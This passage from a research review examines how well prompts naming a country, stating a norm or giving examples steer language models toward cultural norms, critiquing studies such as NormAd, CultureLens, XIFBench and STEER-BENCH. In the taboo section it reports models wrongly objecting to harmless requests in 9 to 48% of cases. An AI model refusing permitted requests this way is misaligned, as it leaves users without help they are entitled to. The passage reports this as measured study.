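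A follow-up by Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured noise more directly. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to 12 models, using ten ways to say "an average human being" in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one prompt ten times. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise ratio = (*σ*ᵣₑₚₑₐₜ + *σ*ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ) / *σ*ₘₒdₑₗₛ

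The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation across repeated runs plus the standard deviation across prompts. Its denominator is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated, including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o's default was from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units.

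The ratio measures whether a test can distinguish two models, not whether naming a country has an effect, and none of these prompts named a country. Adding the two standard deviations also gives an upper estimate of the noise. Still, the large shifts from tone alone are a good reason to distrust a single map position for a model, especially one based on one prompt.

### Are models less like people than foreigners are?

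Khan and colleagues tested whether prompts could steer models towards the answers of people from 15 countries. Their hand-written prompt told each model to imagine being from one of the countries and to answer as a typical person from there. They also used DSPy to build an optimised prompt with examples. They treated each set of answers as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and measured the straight-line distance between lists. With the hand-written prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With the optimised prompt, they were 1.94 times as far. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a culture than a prompted model is.

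This comparison depends on what the human lists contain. GlobalOpinionQA records the distribution of answers in each country, and Khan and colleagues seem to use one list per country, so the lists are almost certainly national averages. Averages differ from each other much less than individual people do, but a model that picks one option per question produces a list like an individual's.

As a rough example, suppose 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% of people choose the four options, which score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The average is 0.43, and the standard deviation of individual answers is 0.30. If the standard deviation between countries on a typical question is 0.114, two national averages differ by about 0.114 × √2, or 0.16. A real person chosen at random would then score about 1.9 (0.30 / 0.16) against their own country's average.

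The optimised prompt's 1.94 is therefore about what a real citizen might score, so it does not support the claim that the models answered unlike humans. A well-informed model could still have done much better, because the prompt asked for a typical person. If a model always chose the option closest to the country's average, its typical error would be about 0.10, which gives a ratio of 0.6.

Averaging cannot explain the figure of 6.14. In the same example, a model that guessed at random would score about 2.3, and one that always chose the option furthest from the average would score about 3.5. A score of 6.14 would require a typical error of 0.99 on a scale of length 1. Either the national averages were much closer together than the 0.114 suggests, or the human and model answers differed in their scaling or in the order of the options. Until someone resolves this, the figure is weak evidence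 about prompting.

The ratio also leaves out each model's default answers, so it can't show whether naming a country brought the answers closer to that country or further away. In tests that include default answers, such as Daryani and colleagues', naming a country moves newer models' answers much closer to that country.

### Does a Chinese prompt make a model answer more like Chinese people?

A similar dispute concerns the language of the prompt. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological tests to GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE. Both models' answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese, with more weight on relationships and context, and more independent and analytic in English. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence of cultural tendencies in the models.

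Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that the study used only two models and between 4 and 12 items per task. Because the original items were not public, they built their own versions of the tasks and ran them on eight newer models, with 30 to 60 items per experiment. In the first experiment, which asked whether people and relationships would improve, switching between English and Chinese changed the average score by 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale. Adding a sentence saying that people often grow and change raised it by 0.165, about 30 times as much.

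That sentence is relevant to whether a relationship will improve, though, so it is not a placebo. People might well raise their estimates after reading it too. The prompt also included an example in which a scenario with this sentence scored 0.7, so the models had a demonstration of the effect.

Several other design choices could have hidden an effect of language. The published prompt template told the models not to make assumptions about cultural background, and to give a neutral rating if the scenario contained too little detail. In the second experiment, on whether behaviour comes from personality or circumstances, the instructions in both languages asked for an average Chinese person's answers, which removes much of the difference the experiment was meant to detect.

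The second experiment also shows how an average can hide real effects. Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale, while GPT-4.1's and ERNIE's were nearly 0.2 points lower. All three differences were statistically significant, but the effect across all eight models was not. Sun and Wang make a good case that two models cannot represent all of them, but their results are less convincing as evidence that language has no effect.

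The only reply they report came from *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. The journal declined to publish their criticism, saying that it did not challenge the study's conclusions fundamentally enough.

Sun and Wang also point out that telling the model to play a Chinese person can change these tendencies, and they see this as evidence that the tendencies are not deep-seated. This is encouraging for norm prompting, because a developer needs the answers to change on request. A test has to vary language and country separately to tell their effects apart. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) does this by adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to prompts in English and in the country's own language.

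### What a sound test needs

Testing whether a shift is cultural first requires a control prompt with the same form as the cultural one. Random changes in a model's answers rarely bring them closer to one particular country's, so a closer match to that country's survey results is harder to dismiss as a placebo effect than a shift alone. But a placebo effect can still produce a closer match when the model's default answers are extreme. GPT-4o's were far toward the self-expression end of the cultural map, so any change to the prompt that made them more moderate would have brought them closer to most countries.

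Naming the wrong country is a good control for this. If "Jordan" brings the answers closer to Jordanians than "Finland" does, moderation alone cannot be the reason. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) includes a wrong-country condition of this kind. The part of the gain that belongs to the culture is then:

cultural gain = gain with the right country − gain with the control

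If the right country brings the answers 0.08 closer and the wrong one 0.05, the prompt deserves credit for only 0.03.

The test should also present the options in several orders, with and without the country in the prompt. If the test uses only one order, a model that tends to pick the first option can appear to agree with any country whose respondents tend to choose that option. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) averages over different option orders and prompt styles before measuring what a country persona adds.

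Repeated runs show how much answers vary when nothing changes. They need to use the randomness setting that users will get, because repeats at the lowest setting hide most of the variation. Nguyen and Ahmad found no variation across repeats for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only because of how they ran it. When they reworded the prompt, its answer to the question on homosexuality changed in 25 of 29 versions.

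Refusals should be counted separately. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt. These are among the topics on which countries differ most, so leaving the questions out would make the test easier, and scoring the refusals as unchanged answers would make the model look perfectly stable on those questions.

A prompt tuned on one set of questions needs testing on another, which Eren and colleagues did not do. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their design before running the experiment, because choosing the format afterwards can produce almost any conclusion.

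Some findings do hold up under checks like these. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models how appropriate everyday behaviour is in different societies, using a main prompt and two alternatives. In all 12 combinations of model and prompt, the estimates differed less between societies than people's own answers did. Writing the prompt in a local language sometimes made the estimates differ more, but did not consistently make them more accurate.

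## Do stated norms and examples work better than a country's name?

Stating a norm improves a model's advice more than naming a country does, and doing both works better than doing either alone. Examples are less reliable. In one experiment they improved most of the answers a model had been getting wrong, but in another they weakened the effect of a persona prompt.

### Country, value and rule in NormAd

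NormAd, the 2024 etiquette test by Rao and colleagues, has 2,633 stories about eating, visiting, gift-giving and basic etiquette. GPT-4 wrote them from Cultural Atlas entries and left out any hint of where they take place. The prompts then gave models increasing amounts of information about the same story by adding the country, the country and a value, or a rule stating the norm.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B did best. They judged 51 to 56% of the stories correctly when given only the country, and 59 to 63% when also given the value. GPT-4 reached 87.6% and Mistral 7B 81.8% when given the rule, though GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had helped create the stories. Two graduate students given the rule judged 95.6% of a 480-story sample correctly. Students from India, China and South Korea scored about 90% on stories from their own countries when given the country and the value,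 but they judged only 36 stories.

The models did better when a character followed a norm than when the character broke one. Rao and colleagues suspect that a general bias toward agreement explains this. Gift stories were the hardest category, because gift norms often specify details such as the number or colour of the presents. Some newer models still have trouble with gift stories. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), a rerun of NormAd on current models, reports that when the prompt gave only the country, GPT-5.6 accepted 19 Latin American stories in which a gift broke a norm, while Gemini 3.8 accepted one.

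The models did worst on stories labelled neutral, which neither follow nor break the rule in the prompt. Even with the rule in the prompt, five of the best models averaged 42% on these stories, against 98% for people. In one story, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the rule says that it is fine to compliment food whatever one thinks of it. The expected answer is "neutral" because the rule has nothing to do with sharing, but "yes, that's acceptable" is also a sensible answer. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* points out that the country in these items is also incidental. For example, one item pairs a story based on Austrian etiquette with Peru.

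Rao and colleagues generated equal numbers of stories for the three labels, so a model that got 42% of the neutral stories and all the others right would score only about 81% overall. Much of the gap between models and people could come from the meaning of "neutral" rather than from difficulty applying a norm.

### Separating the country from the norm

Arif and colleagues avoided the neutral label in CultureLens, the test they built from the same source. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted individual norms for 75 countries and wrote a situation for each norm without naming the country. It then wrote separate sentences stating the country, the norm and the norm's opposite. For 3,495 of the 9,261 situations, it also wrote a sentence expressing one of 19 values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined, such as humility or tradition. The separate sentences let Arif and colleagues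 test each piece of information alone and in combination. Three people checked samples and rated how well the situations matched the norms, giving an average of 4.79 out of 5.

The table shows the results for true information. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct forced choices and the second is the percentage of open-ended answers that the judges called aligned. The rows with a value cover only the 3,495 situations that have one.

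| Added to the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| Value | 81.6 / 64.3 | 94.1 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 75.1 |
| Norm | 85.6 / 76.0 | 97.8 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 82.4 |
| Country and value | 85.4 / 75.9 | 93.5 / 77.8 | 95.5 / 88.8 |
| Country and norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
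| All three | 94.7 / 93.2 | 98.9 / 91.8 | 99.5 / 98.1 |

In the open-ended test, 58 to 75% of answers were aligned when the prompt gave only the country, 76 to 82% when it gave only the norm and 93 to 96% when it gave both. In every model, adding the country to the norm increased alignment for at least 74 of the 75 countries. The highest scores are partly due to the test's design, because the judges compared each answer with the same norm stated in the prompt. A model could do well by repeating the norm as advice. The scores show that these models usually follow a true norm when given one, which is what a developer wants from such a prompt, but they are weak evidence of how well the models understand the culture.

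### The default toward English-speaking countries

With no cultural information in the prompt, open-ended answers were aligned 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other 70 countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points, and adding the norm cut it to between 1 and 3. Giving only a value barely reduced the gap.

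The default consists of specific habits. Arif and colleagues read 45 answers that conflicted with the norms of other countries, and 44 recommended a definite behaviour. Recommendations included calling a colleague by their first name, filling a silence in a meeting, and giving every opinion equal weight regardless of the speaker's age, and one answer described a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional.

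The models' internal states also provide evidence of the default. Arif and colleagues compared each model's internal state just before it answered, with and without the country in the prompt. In all three models, naming the United States changed the state less than naming any other country did. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it tended to improve the answers, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. This fits the idea that the models already answer roughly as if the prompt had named the United States, although a correlation can't show that the change in state causes the improvement.

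The default is American on some subjects but not others. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, asked models which country a user came from when the conversation contained no clues. The models often gave no guess, but the United States was the most common guess, and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 94% of the time. But when the same models had to give a temperature or a distance without any clues, they mostly used metric units.

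### Why a norm needs a country

Adding the country's name to a stated norm helps mostly when the norm differs from the model's default answer. Arif and colleagues split the norms by whether they matched that default. For countries outside the English-speaking five, models followed matching norms 94 to 97% of the time even without the country's name. They followed differing norms 61 to 67% of the time without the name and 88 to 92% with it. The differing norms account for about nine tenths of the overall benefit of naming the country.

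One norm in the test is that most people point at things with their chin. When the prompt named no country, Gemma answered that this was false and that people point with a finger. When the prompt named Samoa, Gemma recommended pointing with the chin. Qwen described a Saudi gesture for "come here" as "incorrect or even rude" in many cultures, but endorsed it when the prompt mentioned Saudi Arabia.

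Without a country, "most people point with their chin" reads as a claim about people in general, which is false. Some of the resistance to unfamiliar norms, including Gemma's, is therefore a reasonable response to an incomplete prompt. Developers should still name the country, as in "In Samoa, people point with their chin." A user who describes an unfamiliar custom without saying where they live may get advice that ignores it about a third of the time.

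Such users may not notice. In small samples of answers that didn't follow the norm, Qwen usually disputed it openly, and Gemma usually acknowledged it and then watered it down. Llama usually gave its default advice without disputing the norm at all. (The country's name makes a false norm more persuasive too, at least for Llama and Gemma.)

Adding more norms does not always help. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) put norms derived from survey answers into prompts. With one way of deriving them, two models did best with three norms, while a third did best with the fewest or the most.

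### What a value leaves open

A value indicates what matters in a situation but not what to do about it. This is often enough in the forced-choice test, because the model only needs to decide which of two actions fits the value better. When given only a value, the models chose correctly 82 to 94% of the time. When they answered in their own words, only 61 to 75% of their answers were aligned, which is no better overall than the 63 to 77% they reached on the same situations when given only the country.

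A country's name and a stated value complement each other. When the prompt asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and long walks. This is reasonable advice, but it omits the documented norm that free time revolves around family. When the prompt also included the value, Gemma put visiting family first. Llama's advice on who should represent a company in Sudan changed in the same way. Given only the country, it recommended someone with language skills and knowledge of the industry. Once the prompt also said that authority and status matter, it recommended a senior, respected figure. The models apparently already associated these behaviours with the countries, and the value helped them pick the relevant one.

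Adding the value to the country's name raised the share of aligned answers by 8 to 13 points. DeepSeek wrote each value sentence from the norm, so some of these sentences might have restated it. Arif and colleagues checked this by counting the content words that the value and the norm shared. The gain was 7 to 11 points where they shared none and 13 to 22 points where they shared two or more, so overlap in wording accounts for only part of the effect.

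The gain also depended on the value. Telling the models to avoid offending others added only 2 to 6 points, presumably because they recommend politeness anyway. Stating values further from their default, such as tradition and dominance, added 11 to 23 points. A developer who can state only a value will therefore likely gain more from one further from the model's default.

### Choosing the right answer and writing it

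Forced-choice scores were higher than open-ended scores in every row of the table, but this doesn't always mean that the models knew more than they wrote. Some of the correct choices are lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random between the two options for the rest, then:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2, so *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1

The next table applies this correction to the forced-choice scores and sets the results beside the open-ended ones.

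| Added to the question | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 51 / 58 | 67 / 63 | 75 / 75 |
| Value | 63 / 64 | 88 / 61 | 87 / 75 |
| Norm | 71 / 76 | 96 / 77 | 91 / 82 |

When the prompt gives only the country, correcting for lucky guesses nearly removes the gap between picking out a behaviour and recommending it for Gemma and Qwen, and reverses it for Llama. Lucky guesses could therefore explain most of the original difference. When the prompt gives a value or a norm, Gemma and Qwen still pick out many behaviours that they don't recommend in their own words, even after the correction. The correction is rough because it assumes that a model that doesn't know an answer chooses at random, when it probably falls back on its default.

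Arif and colleagues also compared the two formats situation by situation. When a model chose the right option with the country in the prompt, its open-ended answer to the same situation was aligned only 65 to 81% of the time. They then read 60 partially aligned answers. In 36, the advice was accurate about the country but left out the behaviour in question, as in Gemma's answer about the Hungarian weekend. Another 14 offered the behaviour as one option among several, 8 recommended something different, and 2 broke off before the end. Most of these answers were incomplete, but a user might still have found them helpful.

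The gap can be far larger. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested several models on questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria in both formats. GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87.0% of the questions, but human graders judged only 2.3% of its written explanations fully correct. Guessing cannot explain a difference that large, although a complete explanation is a much higher standard than mentioning one behaviour.

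### Knowing a taboo and respecting it

A model can also answer questions about a norm correctly and still help someone break it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They tested knowledge with direct yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hat is an acceptable gift, and behaviour with trap questions, which hide the taboo in an ordinary request. A trap question might ask for a cheerful message to go with the hat. The response should point out the problem instead of just supplying the message.

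GPT-4o mini recognised a taboo but failed to respect it in 68.2% of cases in English. In 27.2% it recognised the taboo and answered safely, and in the remaining 4.5% it did not recognise the taboo. Qwen3-8B similarly recognised but did not respect 63.2% of taboos. Across the 12 model versions and three languages in the study, between 64 and 92% of answers to trap questions were unsafe.

Recognising a taboo seems to have made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini's behaviour. It failed to respect 71% of the taboos it recognised (68.2 out of 95.4) and 73% of those it didn't. But the count of recognised taboos looks too lenient, because He and colleagues counted GPT-4o mini as recognising 95.4% of the taboos when it answered only 76.1% of the individual knowledge questions correctly. Some of the apparent gap between knowledge and behaviour could therefore be due to missing knowledge.

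Trap questions are also a hard test, because the user has already decided to do the wrong thing and the model has to object. A model can also be too cautious. When He and colleagues asked about the same acts in places where they are harmless, such as giving a green hat to a Saudi, the models wrongly objected 9 to 48% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly objected least often in all three languages, but it was also among the models that missed the most traps.

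Miao and colleagues found a similar gap with measurement units, which are easier to score because most countries have one official system. A user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then ask what temperature a picture shows. With one such clue, the best models from each family identified the user's country about 80% of the time, but their use of local units rose much more slowly. With two clues, they identified the country almost every time but still often used the wrong units.

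Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap in the best models. They had the necessary facts but did not combine them unless prompted. A stated norm makes this step unnecessary, so it can improve an answer even when the model already knows the norm.

### What an exemplar leaves the model to infer

An example shows a norm in use, but the model has to infer what the norm is. Suppose a prompt gives three Indonesian examples in which a host puts a wedding present aside. They fit the rule that hosts don't open gifts in front of the giver, but they also fit a rule that applies only to weddings, or a rule that the couple opens all the presents together the next day. If setting the present aside was option A each time, they fit "always choose A" as well. A stated norm rules out most of these readings, so the model only has to apply it.

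Fixed examples cause a related problem in evaluation. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues that tests that rely on them struggle to capture culture as something people practise, because what counts as a good answer varies between and within cultures.

Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, tested whether models can pick up a country's values from survey answers. They used 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, each with a gap and two ways to fill it, such as "Religion is _ to me" with "important" or "unimportant". They asked the models for ten answers to each statement and compared them with the national majority's answer. In English, Llama 3 8B gave at least one answer that differed from the American majority's for 117 statements. They then added five other statements to the prompt, completed with the American majority's answers.

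When the five exemplars resembled the test statement in wording, Llama's answers improved for 73% of the 117 statements and got worse for 18%. Most improvements removed at least 80% of the error. Randomly chosen exemplars helped less. Across the five models in the study, answers in English improved for 51 to 73% of statements. The method also worked in other languages, though it failed more often in some. For example, Mistral's answers in Romanian improved for 59% of statements but got worse for 33%.

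These figures probably overstate the benefit. Choenni and Shutova tested exemplars only on statements where the model had made a mistake. Llama answered the other 120 statements correctly all ten times, so exemplars could not have improved those answers but could have made them worse. Choenni and Shutova also didn't try exemplars from the wrong country, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the American values in the exemplars and how much from their topic.

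Llama's explanations suggest that the topic mattered a lot. In one case, the exemplars expressed no confidence in the press, the banks or parliament, but complete confidence in the courts and the police. Llama then completed a statement about the government with "no" confidence, explaining that the speaker distrusted some kinds of institution and trusted others. This is a sensible inference, but it doesn't require knowing anything about Americans. In rare cases, Llama explained only that it should agree because the earlier answers had agreed. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but a model that followed this rule would answer wrongly when a statement's wording was reversed.

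Choenni and Shutova describe their setting as somewhat artificial. Users rarely ask an assistant to fill in survey statements, and better survey answers may not lead to better advice.

### When exemplars weaken a persona

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied models as judges of images. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored 626 generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture from the two countries. They used a scale from 1 to 5 to answer questions on which tastes differ, such as how appealing a convenience-store meal looks. Raters mostly agreed within each group, but the two groups' average scores were slightly negatively correlated (−0.12).

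Six models then rated the same pictures. Lee and colleagues placed the models' ratings on a scale from −1, the Chinese raters' consensus, to +1, the American consensus. For Chinese images, the models averaged −0.20 when told to answer as an American, still on the Chinese side. Adding five examples, each a picture with a human rating, moved the average back toward the Chinese consensus, to between −0.30 and −0.37, even when the ratings came from Americans. Across all the prompts, switching between American and Chinese raters' examples changed the result by at most 0.04.

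The choice of exemplars may explain why their source mattered so little. Each set contained one picture for every score from 1 to 5, so an American set had as many low ratings as a Chinese one, even though American raters scored many of the Chinese images low. A model could learn about American taste only by working out, from five pictures, what distinguished the ones Americans liked from the ones they disliked. The exemplars also weren't chosen to resemble the image being rated, whereas Choenni and Shutova got their best results with similar exemplars.

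The result is harder to interpret because the models rarely gave low scores. Only 6 to 16% of their ratings were 1 or 2, depending on the model. Since the Chinese raters scored the Chinese images more generously, this alone would place the models closer to the Chinese raters. The exemplars did not make low scores more common, but they raised the share of 5s by 4 to 7 percentage points. The models seem to have learned from the exemplars to use the top of the scale more, which a developer adding American exemplars would not want.

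### Norms and exemplars in the same test

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared stated norms and exemplars directly. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, answered 483 questions from SafeWorld, a test in which good advice depends on local norms. Some prompts included three exemplars, while others included norms that a second model had written for that question. A third model checked whether each answer contained at least one claim matching the documented norm.

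With no guidance, 52.4% of the answers matched. Examples raised this to 58.6%, norms written by the larger Qwen3.5-9B to 72.7%, and norms written by Claude Opus 5.5 to 84.3%. Human raters checked 50 of the questions and found that 51% of answers matched without guidance, compared with 73 to 75% with norms from two improved versions of the Qwen writer.

The comparison favours norms because the second model wrote them for each question, while the exemplars were matched only to the type of task. The norms also came from larger models than the one answering the questions. Exemplars about the same subject as the question might have done better.

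Norms did not always help. On 1,885 advice questions from another dataset, CultureBank, 81.3% of answers already matched the documented norm without guidance. Adding norms from the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B lowered this to 67.7%, though Zhang and colleagues gave a score of zero whenever that model failed to produce usable norms. When they instead retrieved the three closest matches from a fixed collection of norms, the share fell to between 45 and 50%. The collection did not necessarily cover the questions, so many retrieved norms were probably irrelevant.

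## How much depends on the model's ability to follow instructions?

A model that follows instructions poorly can't make good use of a cultural prompt, and some very low scores probably reflect unreadable answers more than missing cultural knowledge. Among models that follow instructions well enough to use the prompt, the evidence is mixed on whether following them better helps further. Stating the norms in the prompt helped larger models most in one experiment and generally helped smaller ones most in another. Few studies measure instruction following directly, and most use a model's size or its training in reasoning as a stand-in.

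### Three abilities that can fail separately

Suppose a prompt says that Indonesians do not open gifts in front of the giver, then asks for a birthday party plan in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The model might break the format, say by adding a friendly sentence at the end, so that the developer's software rejects the plan even though its advice was right. It might stop following the norm partway through, setting the presents aside at the start of the plan and scheduling a gift-opening at the end. Or it might follow patterns from its training instead of the norm, as Gemma did when it answered that people point with a finger, not their chin.

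These failures need separate tests because they have different remedies. A few lines of code can often repair a broken format. A shorter task or a reminder may help a model that drops the norm halfway through, and naming the country in the prompt may be enough for one that resists the norm.

Giving a norm the right priority is also different from obeying the prompt, because a model that always puts the prompt first will follow false norms too. Arif and colleagues found that compliance depended on how much authority the prompt gave a norm, not on whether the norm matched the model's own knowledge.

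### Following several constraints at once

Li, Chen and colleagues' *XIFBench* (2025) tested nine models on 558 instructions in six languages. The researchers started with 93 ordinary requests and had GPT-4o write harder versions of each by adding one to five constraints. GPT-4o also split every instruction into yes-or-no questions, such as whether each section has at most two sentences. The researchers then used Google Translate to translate the English instructions into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. GPT-4o judged the answers, and human annotators agreed with about 95% of its verdicts.

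In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of individual requirements that the model met, and the second is the percentage of instructions for which it met every requirement.

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.3 / 78.1 | 91.9 / 75.8 | 92.0 / 71.7 | 89.5 / 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.6 / 76.9 | 90.8 / 69.2 | 92.8 / 73.8 | 90.8 / 65.6 |
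| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1 / 66.1 | 75.9 / 46.1 | 76.1 / 43.5 | 74.5 / 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.7 / 70.9 | 76.4 / 40.2 | 80.9 / 42.7 | 73.4 / 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.5 / 67.7 | 85.4 / 57.2 | 82.3 / 51.3 | 40.9 / 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 / 58.9 | 63.2 / 25.3 | 66.8 / 27.2 | 38.6 / 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 41.0 | 59.6 / 21.1 | 10.0 / 1.1 |

Model size does not predict these results well. Qwen 2.5 72B did about as badly in Swahili as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, while Llama 3.1 70B met nearly three quarters of the requirements.

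Li and colleagues take the gap between the two numbers as a sign that models can handle individual constraints but struggle with whole instructions. Multiplying probabilities explains most of this gap. If a model meets each requirement with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ. The instructions average 4.66 requirements, and GPT-4o meets 93.6% of individual requirements in English, so it should meet every requirement in an instruction about 73% of the time (0.936^4.66), slightly less than the 76.9% observed. For Qwen 2.5 72B in Hindi, the prediction is 40% and the result was 51.3%. A developer who adds a norm, a tone, a length limit and a format to one prompt should expect more answers to miss at least one of them.

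This test measures how well a model follows several constraints at once, which is similar to following one norm throughout a long answer, but not the same. None of the studies discussed here varies the length of the answer while keeping the norm fixed.

How well a model follows instructions also depends on the kind of constraint. In the three models that Li and colleagues examined more closely, performance held up best across languages for constraints on format and number. It dropped most in low-resource languages for constraints on style and situation, with constraints on content in between. A persona prompt is a situation constraint because it asks the model to play a role, so a model that correctly formats a numbered list in Swahili may still fail to answer as the person described.

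Li and colleagues also compared culturally specific instructions with universal ones. The specific ones, 136 of the 465 harder instructions, mention things that people in some places might not know, such as Jesus Christ or YouTube. Performance on these fell slightly faster from well-resourced to less-resourced languages, mainly for the small model GLM-4-9B and hardly at all for Gemini. This is only indirect evidence about norm prompting, because a model can follow an instruction that mentions YouTube without adopting anyone's norms. Two annotators also agreed on only 80% of a sample when labeling instructions as specific or universal.

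The effect of language also varies from one instruction to another. *Imperative Interference* (2026) scored four models on 22 tests in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. Three did best in English, but Mistral did worst in English (0.726) and best in Mandarin (0.819). On one instruction, Haiku scored perfectly in English and zero in Mandarin. A cultural prompt that works in English therefore needs retesting in each language users will write in.

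### Steering models toward online communities

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit communities instead of countries. Its 30 contrasting pairs include parents and people who have chosen not to have children, and keto dieters and vegans. GPT-4o read samples of real comments and wrote multiple-choice questions with the answer each community would give, producing 5,552 question-and-answer pairs. Thirteen models then answered in five settings: with no context, with the community's name, with 12 examples on other topics, with 12 on the same topic, and with both the name and the same-topic examples.

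The best models reached about 65%, and larger models generally scored higher. Chen and colleagues conclude that steerability improves with size. But larger models also scored higher with no context, so the gain over the no-context score is a better measure of steerability.

| Model | No context | Name and exemplars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 49.3 | 58.6 | +9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.9 | 61.3 | +9.4 |
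| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.7 | 61.0 | +9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53.2 | 64.5 | +11.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.7 | 64.1 | +11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.1 | 36.6 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5 | 55.5 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.9 | 64.6 | +9.7 |

Among the Qwen models, a 24-fold increase in size added only two points to the gain. Size made more difference among the Llama models, mostly because context made the smallest one worse. Llama 3.2 3B lost about nine points when the prompt added only the community's name and ten when it added unrelated exemplars. These losses seem to come more from difficulty with the longer prompt than from a lack of knowledge about particular communities.

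DeepSeek-V3 scored between 26 and 32% in all five settings, when random guessing among four options would score 25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that it was poorly aligned with English-speaking communities because of its training data, which they describe as mostly not in English. A formatting or scoring fault seems at least as likely, because a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 49% with no context. The prompt asked for a single letter, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they scored replies that contained anything else.

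Some of the published averages are also wrong. With same-topic exemplars, Mistral 7B has an overall score of 64.2%, above its best score in any of the 19 subject areas, 63.0%. Llama 3.1 8B has an overall score of 43.2%, below its worst subject score of 47.9%. The comparison with people is doubtful too. Chen and colleagues describe human accuracy as 81%, but this figure appears to be Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. The people also chose between two options, while the models chose from four.

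More context did not always help, even for strong models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with just the community's name (62.0%) and slightly worse when the prompt also contained exemplars (59.8%). Fine-tuning on the exemplars usually worked worse than putting them in the prompt. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, scored 56.5% after fine-tuning and 60.7% with same-topic exemplars in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues did not measure instruction following, but four of their models also appear in XIFBench, which allows a rough comparison.

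| Model | English instructions followed in full (%) | Gain from name and exemplars (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.7 | 11.4 |

Models that followed more instructions tended to gain more from the cultural context. But four models are too few to establish a link. The better instruction followers were also mostly the larger models, so something else that comes with size could explain the gains.

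XIFBench and *Imperative Interference* measure instruction following directly, but neither tests whether a model adopts a culture's norms. STEER-BENCH and NORMCRAFT relate their results to model size, and *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* relates its results to model size and reasoning training. None of the five measures both instruction following and cultural steering in the same models.

### Norms written from survey answers

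*Reasoning Shapes Alignment* tests Cultural Norm-based Cultural Alignment (CNCA), a method in which a model writes a country's norms from survey data and then uses them. The experiment covers 18 countries and 261 World Values Survey questions on 13 topics. The norms are based on five questions per topic, and the other 196 questions are used for the test.

In the most successful version, the model turns each of the five questions and its most common answer into a sentence, then condenses the sentences into a general norm. For religion in the United States, the norm was that Americans hold core beliefs about God, life after death, heaven and hell. Like many of these norms, it is closer to a survey finding, because it describes what people believe more than how they expect others to behave.

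The test prompt tells the model that it is a real person with the country's cultural background, adds the norms for the topic, and asks for the number of one option. The comparison prompt is the same without the norms, so it already names the country. The score for a country is:

*S* = 100 × (1 − √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²) / *D*)

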